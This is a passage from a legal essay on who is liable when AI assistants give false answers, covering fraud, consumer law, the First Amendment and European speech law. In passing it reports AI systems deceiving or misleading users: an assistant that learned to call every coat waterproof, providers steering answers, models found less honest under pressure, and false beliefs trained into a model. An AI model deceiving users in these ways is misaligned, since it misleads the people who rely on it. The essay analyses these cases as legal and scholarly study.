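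In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that companies could escape any rule that depends on intent by giving the work to a machine that has none. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. Courts that cannot inspect a person's mind can already ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew that an act was almost certain to cause harm as if he had intended it. They can also disregard intention and ask whether the person behaved reasonably.

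Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human defendant to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had understood their effect, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and does not fear prosecution. Ayres and Balkin therefore compare a system that produces falsehoods to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They argue that its designers should choose training material with care,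 test and filter the system, and keep updating it.

This proposal would suit case B because the father would only have to prove that a reasonable provider would have checked its assistant's answers about children's medicine, not what anyone at the company thought.

It is less convincing as a reform of fraud. If courts replaced the knowledge requirement with a test of unreasonable design but still awarded fraud damages, a careless provider would pay as much as a dishonest one. Lawyers already make this complaint about section 2(1) of the 1967 Act. A court could avoid the problem by applying the negligence measure of damages, but the claim would then effectively be one for negligence.

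The point about chilling is also incomplete, because the assistant's provider fears being sued even if the assistant doesn't, and the provider decides which questions the assistant will answer. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect defamers just because listeners might want to hear the defamation. But the listeners in case B want correct doses, and a provider afraid of lawsuits might withhold those too. A test of reasonable care reduces this danger but does not remove it.

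In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that intent can apply to machines because legal intent has never described a person's inner life. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia farmer claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or company behind the system. They support this with experimental evidence that AI agents persist with goals and form their own strategies.

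The two proposals are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest, since Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions. They would differ over the shop assistant that was trained only on sales and learned to call every coat waterproof. Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the shop's training method was reasonable, while Gervais and Nay could treat the claim as a deliberate lie. That describes the wrong better, but a lie is harder to prove, so the test of reasonable design would be more useful to most customers, though they would still need some of the shop's records.

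### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law avoids most of these problems because it does not require intent. The FTC set out its test for deception under Section 5 in a 1983 policy statement. As ICLE summarises it, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a particular group if the practice is aimed at one. The representation must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or choose. Because the test is whether consumers are likely to be misled, the FTC need not find anyone who actually was.

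The shop in case A meets all three conditions. Its assistant made a false statement, a reasonable customer would believe it, and the right to return a coat affects whether people buy one. One wrong reply would be unlikely to interest a federal agency, but the same reply to thousands of customers might. The customer herself cannot sue under Section 5.

Misrepresentation law is harder to apply to the case of the father's dose, because the answer was the product the provider supplied, not a description of it. A regulator would have to rely on what the provider had claimed about the assistant. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy takes the same approach.

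Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. The FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which sold an AI service as a substitute for a lawyer; Evolv, which sold weapons scanners; and Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado's detector was 53% accurate on general text. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, approves of such cases because anyone can test whether the product does what the company claims.

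Sayyed objects to treating slogans the same way. He regards AI companies' phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, exaggerated praise that consumers don't take literally. Under the 1983 statement, if an implied claim isn't clear from the words themselves, the FTC needs evidence, such as surveys, that reasonable consumers understand the words that way. He is right that a slogan gives consumers very little assurance of accuracy. However, the more a company says about what its expert can do, the harder it is to call the description puffery.

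European law is similar in form. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a Hungarian cable company that had told a departing customer the wrong end date for his last bill, so that he paid two companies for the same few days. The court found it irrelevant that the mistake was unintentional, that it affected only one person, and that he could have found the right date himself. The ruling is a very strong precedent for a European customer in case A.

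Britain has a version in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed it. It expects them to test the agent, have experienced staff review its conversations, and correct errors quickly. It can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

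The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on the company's claims about ChatGPT's safety. They therefore need not trace the falsehood to a particular answer, as they would if they sued over individual conversations. The focus on safety also helps them under the FTC's test, which many state laws resemble. Sayyed notes that the FTC presumes claims about health or safety to be material. OpenAI could still reply that "safe" is too general to be a factual promise, and the states would then need to point to specific assurances.

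The Texas attorney general's allegation about ChatGPT's reliability is weaker. No assistant is free of errors, and OpenAI has stated publicly that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The state would need to show that the marketing led people to expect fewer errors than ChatGPT makes.

### Whether "may be inaccurate" cancels the marketing

Providers promote their assistants prominently but put warnings about them in the fine print. Wachter and colleagues note that Microsoft compared its Bing assistant to a research assistant and personal planner, but advised users to double-check the facts before making decisions based on its answers. Anthropic tells users in its terms, which ICLE quotes, not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them. Anyone who followed that advice strictly would have little use for an assistant's answers to factual questions.

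ICLE relies on such warnings to argue against most deception claims. The warnings are a good answer to an allegation that a provider promised perfect accuracy, but they do not defeat an allegation that it made a narrower promise, such as that its assistant is suitable for medical questions. Users who read that outputs may contain errors also do not learn that the company has chosen some of those errors. Notices therefore protect providers much better against complaints about hallucinations than against complaints about steering.

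The place and wording of a notice also matter. Sayyed criticises much of the FTC's proposal but agrees that a disclaimer buried in terms of service is inadequate and that fine print does not cure a prominent contrary impression. A disclosure must be clear, and strong enough to displace the expectation the advertising created.

In negligence, a notice can prevent a duty from arising, as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*, or make reliance unreasonable. Air Canada's case does not show how much protection a notice gives, because the airline tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2* advises organisations to make clear that a chatbot is AI-powered and may hallucinate. A shop would have a stronger defence if its assistant told customers to confirm a refund on the returns page and linked to it, because they would then know what to check. Even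 then, a court might question why the shop offers an assistant for refund questions if customers may not rely on its replies.

The law limits how far a company can use such words to escape liability. Under the 1967 Act, a contract term that excludes liability for misrepresentation is valid only if the company proves it is reasonable. A separate fairness test applies to consumer contracts. British traders cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by negligence, so no notice could do that in case B. A provider could still argue that its warning made the father's reliance unreasonable. Ayres and Balkin would give notices even less effect, since in product cases a warning does not excuse careless design. In defamation, the Taskforce thinks a clear warning can affect how readers understand a statement.

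### Readers whom nobody can count

Misrepresentation law works best between two people who are dealing with each other. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered liability for a careless statement that reached strangers. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified that a rubber importer was solvent when it was not. They supplied 32 copies of the accounts, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders and others, but not knowing which ones. Ultramares relied on one copy, lent the importer money and lost it.

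Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for negligence because he feared that a single blunder could expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Section 552 of the *Restatement* is somewhat more generous to plaintiffs, but limits claims to a person or limited group that the speaker meant to guide or knew would receive the information. Courts have been even more reluctant to hold publishers liable to readers for errors.

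Cardozo did allow the fraud claim to continue. The accountants had certified as a matter of their own knowledge that the balance sheet matched the company's books, and a jury could find that they had no such knowledge. Someone who claims to know something can therefore commit fraud even if they believe it is true. An assistant that states a guess in an expert's tone does something similar, but its provider can point to notices that disclaim the certainty the tone conveys.

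The *Ultramares* limit does not protect the provider in case B from the father, because the assistant was answering his question and he was not one of an unknown crowd of readers. A provider may have millions of users, but each has an account or at least a conversation with it. Cardozo's concern about the amount of liability is still relevant, because one flaw in training can produce the same wrong dose in thousands of conversations. But the provider can correct the flaw for everyone at once, whereas an accountant cannot recall a certificate from people he has never heard of.

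Case C is much closer to *Ultramares*, because the assistant replies in public and the provider does not know who the readers are. Cursor likewise did not know the developers who read on Reddit about the subscription rule its bot had invented. More basically, section 552 does not compensate voters for a lost vote. The student in case D has lost no money either, and he cannot identify a misrepresentation unless a sentence in his famine history is false.

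## Why the law tolerates more falsehood in public speech than in commerce

Misrepresentation law offers almost nothing to the voter in case C or the student in case D. A legislature could write a new law for them, but in the United States that law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment's protection for false speech depends largely on whether the speaker is selling something.

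### Misleading advertisements

From 1942 until the mid-1970s, American courts treated purely commercial advertising as outside the First Amendment. That ended with *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which consumers challenged a state law that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that a customer may care more about drug prices than about the day's most urgent political debate. But it protected only truthful advertising, and states could still ensure that commercial information flowed "cleanly as well as freely".

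Four years later the Court turned this into a test. New York had banned electricity companies from promoting the use of electricity, in order to save energy. The Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) asks four questions about such a restriction:

1. Does the speech concern a lawful activity, and is it free of anything misleading? If not, the government may ban it.
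2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

In Central Hudson (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities because it was broader than necessary. The ban also stopped utilities from promoting uses of electricity that would have saved energy. Misleading advertising fails the first part of the Court's test, so the government can ban it without having to satisfy the rest.

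Governments can also make advertisers add information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of his services, as long as the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

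A regulator can therefore punish a provider that falsely advertises its assistant as reliable on medicine doses. It might also be able to require the provider to publish an error rate, though the provider would object that the rate is hardly uncontroversial because it varies so much with the choice of questions.

### A lie about a medal

In 2007, at his first public meeting as a board member of a California water district, Xavier Alvarez falsely said that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, America's highest military award. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to claim a military medal falsely, punishable by up to a year in prison if the medal was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the Act. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act violated the First Amendment, though the six justices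 in the majority did not agree on why.

In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The government argued that false statements have no value and so deserve no protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six justices in the majority, replied that the Court had denied protection to falsehoods only when they involved another legal wrong, such as fraud, defamation or perjury, whereas the Act targeted "falsity and nothing more". He therefore applied the Court's most demanding standard, which requires the government to show that a restriction is actually necessary. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered public respect for the medals. It also could not show that public correction would be inadequate, since people had mocked Alvarez online, the press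 had reported his lie, and a fellow board member had called for his resignation.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result by a milder test, usually called intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its benefits. He read the Act as covering only deliberate lies, but still found it too broad because it covered lies told in family quarrels and bar-room boasting as well as lies that hurt someone. Older laws against lying are narrower. Fraud requires a victim who relied on a material falsehood and suffered injury, and hoax laws generally cover lies likely to cause serious public harm. Breyer suggested that Congress could pass a similar law if it required that the lie cause specific harm, or at least be material. In 2013 Congress passed a new Stolen Valor Act covering only lies told to obtain money, property or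 another tangible benefit.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have upheld even the original Act because it covered only lies about verifiable facts within the speaker's own knowledge.

A law that banned every false answer by an assistant would fail under both Kennedy's approach and Breyer's. A law against false answers on easily checked matters, limited to those likely to cause specific harm, would have a fair chance under Breyer's approach and a poor one under Kennedy's, unless the government proved that corrections would not be enough. But both opinions concern Alvarez, who knew he was lying. Breyer valued the requirement that speakers know their statements are false, because it reassures honest speakers who fear making a mistake. Evans and colleagues' proposed rule against negligent falsehoods has no such requirement, so in this respect it goes further than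 the law the Court struck down. Its defenders would have to argue that assistants, or their providers, have a weaker claim to protection than Alvarez did.

### Whether the reasons for the difference hold up

Judges have given several reasons for treating advertisers more strictly than other speakers, most often that the seller knows the facts. In the *Virginia* case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that an advertiser can check claims about his own product before making them, while the press often has to assemble a story from sketchy and conflicting sources before a deadline.

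Stewart's reasoning fits case A well, since nobody knows the shop's returns rule better than the shop, but it fits the other three cases poorly. The provider of a general assistant has no inside knowledge of fevers, elections or famines, and in that respect is closer to Stewart's newspaper. It does know how its assistant performed in testing and what aims it trained the assistant to pursue. Stewart's reasoning is therefore a good argument for policing what providers say about their assistants, including what they leave out about steering, but a weak one for policing the assistants' answers. His reasoning also matches the boundary of commerce only roughly. The date in case C is easier to check than many claims about skin cream, and Breyer relied on how easily a fact can be verified without asking whether the speaker was selling anything.

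Judges also argue that strict rules are unlikely to silence commercial speech, because companies must advertise to make a profit. That is plausible for a provider's marketing. Its assistant's individual answers are much easier to deter, because a provider that had to pay for every error would keep selling the assistant but have it say less. A further weakness is that newspapers and publishers also depend on profit, yet the Court has long held that selling a book or a film does not reduce its protection.

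Kennedy trusted correction because other people can answer a public falsehood. "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true," he wrote. Alvarez had spoken at a public meeting, where anyone who doubted him could investigate. Nobody else hears what an assistant tells the father in case B. In case C other people can reply beneath the post, but a reader who has already noted the wrong date may never see their replies. Correcting the assistant itself can still work, as it did with some of the models that Full Fact tested, but it helps only people who ask later. This reason also doesn't explain why advertisers get less protection, since advertisements are public too and rivals have a strong motive to rebut them.

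The remaining reason is that governments have a stake in what people believe about politics. Officials who can punish false statements will be judging claims about themselves, their opponents and their wars. Breyer feared selective prosecution, in which officials might charge a pacifist who pretends to be a war hero but ignore supporters of other causes who make the same claim. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar point to the FTC by imagining its policy applied to newspapers. An agency would decide that a newspaper had put ideology above accuracy, then make it change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. The groups are surely right to think this would outrage the public.

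This reason holds up best and separates the test cases better than the others do. The government rarely cares which coat shop a customer prefers, but it may care a great deal which account of a famine students learn. In case C, officials do have a stake in who votes, but a published statute fixes the deadline, so they have little room to bend it. The danger depends less on whether a subject is political than on whether the official who judges the answer has any discretion.

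### Mill and Shiffrin

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic defence of tolerating error. As ICLE summarises his four grounds, a censored opinion may be true, or it may be wrong but contain part of the truth. Even if the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will not understand the reasons for it, and in time they will repeat it as dogma.

All four grounds apply to the history in case D. An official who penalised the assistant's account of the famine might be suppressing the better account, and would certainly discourage the argument from which students learn. The grounds hardly apply to the dose or the voting deadline, because being told the wrong deadline doesn't help anyone understand the right one. Mill was also defending debate, in which truth gains from its "collision with error". An assistant that presents one school's history as settled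 deprives the student of that debate, so Mill's reasoning counts against the assistant's answer as well as against penalising it. His reasoning supports training assistants to present disagreement and opposes letting the state dictate which disagreements count.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends free speech on different grounds and takes a harsher view of lies. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she argues that free speech matters because people need access to one another's minds in order to think, cooperate and treat each other properly. A liar blocks that access by presenting as her belief something she does not believe, so a deliberate lie has little claim to protection of its own. Shiffrin does not conclude that the state should punish every lie, because officials may abuse the power and many lies are trivial. These are reasons for restraint in a particular law, not for a constitutional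 right to lie.

Her argument supports a duty of honesty better than a duty of truth. It would count against a company that trained its assistant to deny a fact the company knew, but not against one whose assistant hallucinated, because nobody had misrepresented a belief. Its weakness, which Breyer identified, is that a prosecutor has to prove what a speaker believed, and a government that wants to harass its critics can usually find one whose sincerity looks doubtful.

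### Goods and ideas

Two economists at the University of Chicago questioned the distinction between public speech and commerce. In 1964 Aaron Director called free speech "the only area where laissez-faire is still respectable". He thought this odd, because for most people the freedom to choose work, investments and purchases matters as much as the freedom to join in public discussion.

His colleague Ronald Coase (1974) went further, arguing in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* that the two markets do not differ fundamentally. In both, in his view, producers have some reasons to be honest and some not to be, consumers are partly ignorant, and regulators mean well but are often incompetent and open to pressure from special interests. Most people, he observed, assume instead that officials regulate goods competently and in good faith but would regulate ideas badly and from bad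 motives. They also assume that consumers choose goods poorly but judge opinions very well.

Ronald Coase explained the double standard by the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who work in the market for ideas and want regulation for everyone else. His main evidence came from British newspapers, which supported the BBC's broadcasting monopoly because they feared that commercial stations would take their advertising. They also had the early BBC barred from broadcasting news before seven in the evening. It is fair to suspect similar self-interest today when broadcasters, who guard their own editorial freedom, ask governments to regulate AI summaries of the news.

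Coase accepted that soap and books might need different laws, but he wanted the same approach to both. He thought the usual economic tests made a stronger case for intervention in ideas than in goods. Someone who spreads a harmful idea does not pay the people it harms, and the public is poorly placed to judge what it hears. Both problems appeared in the economic argument about assistants.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Time's *Ideas v. Goods* took Coase to be proposing federal regulation of the press. The legal scholar Geoffrey Stone reads him as wanting courts to extend the First Amendment's distrust of government to commerce. Coase's career supports Stone's reading. As editor of the *Journal of Law and Economics* from 1964 to 1982, he published papers that found regulation failing in virtually every case they examined (Henderson 2013). But his argument is conditional.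 If regulators do well enough with goods to be trusted there, they deserve trust with ideas, and if they do not deserve trust with ideas, people should trust them less with goods. The argument does not establish which of these conclusions a legislature should accept.

Supporters of the distinction have a good reply, which Coase came close to before declining to discuss it. They say that democracy needs an unregulated market in ideas. If a government regulates soap badly, newspapers can report the failure and voters can remove the officials responsible, but if it regulates reporting badly, it weakens the means by which voters would find out. This justifies extra distrust of officials where a false statement concerns government or matters that voters must decide, but not special protection for every statement outside commerce. A false statement about a medicine's dose has no better claim to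 that protection when made outside commerce than when printed on the bottle.

### The European approach

European law relies less on categories and more on judges weighing each restriction. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict expression by law if the restriction is necessary in a democratic society for certain aims, such as protecting health or the rights of others. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), Ukraine had convicted a lawyer for handing out copies of a forged newspaper during an election campaign. The newspaper reported that the president had died. The European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated Article 10, which covers passing on information even when it is strongly suspected to be untrue.

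The European Court of Human Rights gives states more latitude to restrict commercial speech. In *markt intern v. Germany* (1989) it upheld, by its president's casting vote, an order against a trade bulletin that had reported a customer's complaint about a mail-order company, although the report was essentially accurate. In commerce, European law therefore lets states restrict some true statements as well as false ones. An American court applying *Central Hudson* would find it difficult to approve the order.

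German constitutional law comes closest to rejecting Kennedy's view. The Federal Constitutional Court protects factual claims because people need facts to form opinions. Claims that the speaker knows to be false, or that have already been proven false, don't serve that purpose and are not protected. In 1994 the court applied this rule to uphold restrictions on a meeting in Munich where the organisers expected speakers to deny the Holocaust. It has also warned judges not to set the duty of truthfulness so high that people become afraid to speak, and it protects a statement as opinion when fact and judgment cannot be separated without distorting the meaning. Under these rules, a false registration deadline would lose protection, while one school of historians' account of a famine would generally keep it.

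Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to its likely audience. The Act exempts recognised news publishers. The offence could apply to someone who uses an assistant to invent a poison scare, but hardly to the provider in case C, where nobody knew about the date or intended any harm. American judges are likewise most willing to let the state punish a lie when the speaker knew the truth and somebody was hurt, although the British offence does not require actual harm.

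### Mushrooms and horseradish

Wrong instructions in public speech can injure people who follow them as badly as a defective machine can, but courts have usually refused to treat the two alike.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. A federal appeals court in California held that liability without fault for defective products covers physical things, not the ideas in a book. It feared that authors facing such liability would stop sharing what they know. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

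The court distinguished earlier rulings that had treated aeronautical charts as products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia resembled a book about how to use such a tool. It added that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce. The father's assistant is hard to classify because it produces sentences, as an author does, but he uses it as a tool to convert a child's weight into a dose. The provider also has a weaker claim than Putnam to being an innocent distributor, since it built the system that composed the answer.

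The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen Zeitung*, had printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who kept it on her ankle for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher, Krone. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper as a physical object. The reader could still rely on national rules about fault.

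The EU has since passed a new Product Liability Directive (2024), which treats software as a product but excludes information. A court will have to decide whether a wrong dose from an assistant counts as information or as a software defect. The provider might argue that it is information, like the horseradish column. The father could reply that the software malfunctioned and made the error itself, rather than reproducing a columnist's mistake.

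*Winter* and *Krone* mainly protect publishers from liability without fault. Neither ruling shows that a provider that tested its assistant poorly should escape a negligence claim, though *Winter* would help a provider that could present itself as a distributor.

### Sorting the four cases

The table gives the likely position of a law that penalised the false or one-sided answer in each case.

| Case | Kind of speech | Under the US Constitution | In Europe |
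|---|---|---|---|
| A. Refund rule | Commercial | Allowed, because the answer misleads a buyer | Allowed |
| B. Medicine dose | Neither advertising nor public debate | Probably allowed for negligence that causes injury | Allowed for fault; liability without fault is unsettled |
| C. Voting deadline | Public, but easily checked | Allowed against deliberate deception; doubtful for honest errors | Allowed if proportionate |
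| D. Historical event | Public and disputed | Almost certainly forbidden | Very hard to justify |

The Supreme Court gave a hint about case C in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). It struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places, but remarked that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That would cover a campaign group that set up an assistant to tell its opponents' supporters the wrong voting date. The remark leaves open whether a state could fine a provider whose assistant gave the wrong date by mistake.

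Sponsored answers are fairly easy to classify under existing case law. Suppose a user asks about kitchen ventilation and the assistant recommends an induction hob because the manufacturer paid for the mention. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets on venereal disease as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and served an economic motive. Under *Central Hudson*, a company does not gain full protection by linking its product to a public debate, such as one about air pollution. A rule requiring the assistant to disclose the payment would also fit *Zauderer*, since the payment is a plain fact. An answer paid for by a political campaign is different because it would not propose a purchase. Disclosure would still be the safest kind of rule there, as the Court has generally upheld requirements that political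 advertisements name who paid for them.

If nobody paid for the recommendation, the assistant is closer to a magazine that reviews products. When the loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a critical review, the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1984 because Bose had not proved that the magazine had published a statement knowing it was false or seriously doubting it. An honest but wrong comparison of two hobs would probably be hard to punish for the same reason. Because a paid answer and an unpaid one could have identical wording, and only the provider and the advertiser know about the arrangement between them, disclosure is more useful to the user than any rule about the content of recommendations.

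### Professional advice

Professional advice is the hardest of the mixed cases. States license doctors and lawyers and punish bad advice, so a legislature might expect to regulate an assistant that gives the same advice. But in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (*NIFLA*), the Supreme Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. California had required clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court found that the rule probably violated the First Amendment. *Zauderer* allows compelled disclosure of uncontroversial facts about the speaker's own services, but this notice covered the state's services and a controversial subject.

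The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) extended this to treatment that consists only of talk. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the ban. On March 31, the Court held by eight votes to one that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned against letting the state enforce a profession's current consensus. American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and on Colorado's reasoning, a law of that period could have forbidden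 counsellors to tell gay clients otherwise.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have always regulated medical care and that Chiles was providing care when she spoke. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision greatly reduces the power of states and professions to limit what professionals say.

For assistants, the effect depends on how a legislature words the duty. A law requiring medical answers to follow the prevailing view would be open to Gorsuch's objection, particularly on disputed treatments. A rule against stating a dose above the safe maximum would not favor either side of such a debate, but it would still restrict answers based on their content. Kagan, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, noted that such rules for doctors' and counsellors' offices raise a harder question,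 which the Court did not decide.

A negligence claim by the father is stronger. Gorsuch distinguished malpractice suits from Colorado's ban because a patient has to prove that the professional breached a duty and that the breach caused an injury, which leaves room for honest disagreement. Breyer had made a similar point about fraud in *Alvarez*. This is a problem for supporters of a new duty. Evans and colleagues want a standard that requires no proof of damage, but such proof is one of the main features American judges look for when deciding whether a law against falsehood leaves enough room for speech.

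## Whether machines may be held to a stricter standard than people

US law lets people tell many lies that injure nobody in particular, as Alvarez did. A rule against negligent falsehoods by AI assistants that required no proof of damage would therefore demand more of an assistant than of the people who use it. Evans and colleagues defend this double standard, arguing that the ordinary checks on lying work poorly on AI and that a high standard would burden society less when it applies to machines.

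### The ordinary checks on lying

The argument starts from a scheme by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in which laws, social norms, markets and the physical world all control what people do. Laws punish fraud and perjury, and acquaintances shun known liars. Markets also discourage lying, because anyone who pays others to lie risks one of them revealing it.

Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for software. A court can still punish the person who deployed it, but that person did not choose the words. Lawyers have since found ways around this problem. Consumer protection law does not require intent, and under the UK Taskforce's approach a court would look for intent among the developers. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, still doubts that defamation law suits AI, because it presupposes a human speaker with a human state of mind. The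 law covers more false statements by AI than it seemed to in 2021, but it still does not cover a false answer given outside commerce that injures nobody able to sue.

Software feels no shame, and Evans and colleagues expected shame to have little effect on the people behind it, who could always call a lie an accident. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. According to Browning, Musk at first said that users had manipulated it, though xAI also apologised at length and said it had reworked the whole system. Public anger therefore did move the company, but over output that anyone could see was vile. A chatbot that gave someone the wrong drug dose in a private chat would not cause the same embarrassment.

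The strongest argument for a stricter standard is that AI lets someone spread a lie without accomplices. Someone who wants a thousand people to repeat a lie has to recruit them, whereas the operator of an AI system needs only software and computing power. A large provider still employs engineers who might report a secret aim, but a shop owner can write a false instruction alone. That instruction does leave a written record, unlike a spoken order to a sales clerk. A law requiring companies to keep their assistants' hidden instructions would replace some of the evidence that whistleblowers now provide.

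These arguments justify some control over AI falsehoods, but they don't show that it should be stricter than the control over people's. A legislature could hold assistants and people to the same standard by treating an assistant's statements like an employee's. The case for a stricter standard therefore depends on how much of a burden it would impose.

### Whether a high standard costs less

Few people could avoid negligent falsehoods for long, because they would have to give up white lies, jokes without caveats and every claim that experts think is probably false. Expert witnesses train themselves to speak this carefully in court, and still make mistakes. Evans and colleagues thought it plausible that AI would do better, as it eventually has in many other fields. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The assistants Full Fact tested gave different answers to the same football question on different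 days, but the tests did not compare them with human advisers. Evans and colleagues would tie the standard to what current systems can do, starting low and raising it as the systems improve. The best assistants could then always meet it, though a small company's assistant might not.

They also suggest that developers might build systems that cannot lie, even when their owners tell them to. Nobody can make a person unable to lie, so this would be the best reason for a separate standard, but developers have not achieved it. In the MASK tests, more knowledgeable models tended to be less honest under pressure, and Slocum's team trained false beliefs into a model. OpenAI says accuracy will never reach 100%. A law that required reliably truthful systems today would in effect ban general assistants.

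A less ambitious law could still do some good. Evans and colleagues note that cutting negligent falsehoods from one statement in five to one in ten would help. But many of the benefits they hope for depend on people being able to rely on a statement without checking it, which they can't do with an assistant that is wrong one time in ten.

Their prediction about monitoring has held up better. They expected automated checks to make it easy to evaluate what AI systems say, and the model that rated claims for Hackenburg's team has since come close to matching professional fact-checkers. Automated checks are more useful for comparing assistants than for punishing single answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are false, and the checker catches 90% of the false ones but also flags 5% of the true ones. It flags 18 false answers and 49 true ones, so nearly three-quarters of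 the flagged answers are true. A regulator who knew the checker's error rates could correct the totals, but could not fairly fine a provider for each flagged answer.

Monitoring real conversations also affects privacy. Evans and colleagues point out that people would not accept having everything they said recorded. But a log of an assistant's answers with enough context to judge them would also contain users' questions about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Regulators could avoid this by asking their own test questions, although they would then miss what happens in long private conversations.

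The last reason is that machines have a weaker claim than people to a right to lie. People sometimes need to lie to protect their privacy, and any body that punishes human falsehood could silence new ideas. A rule that covers only AI would leave people free to voice those ideas. *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) reports serious philosophical doubts that chatbots can hold moral rights. In Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, the constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis ties speech rights to consciousness, moral agency and the capacity to take part in a republic.

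This is probably right about today's assistants, but it settles little, because the objections to the law would come from the company that built the assistant and the people who use it, and they have rights of their own.

### Providers as editors

AI providers can argue that they are editors. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned these laws, a Supreme Court majority reasoned that a platform that chooses and arranges other people's posts is engaged in expression, like a newspaper. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that an AI provider does the same when it selects training text, sets objectives and writes rules for its model. He concedes that the Court did not strictly need its reasoning about expression, because it sent the cases back on another ground, but a majority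 joined that reasoning to guide the lower courts.

Some providers publish their editorial rules. The ACLU cites OpenAI's Model Spec, whose December 2025 version included instructions for ChatGPT not to produce gore and to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. The ACLU compares these rules to the moderation guidelines in *Moody*.

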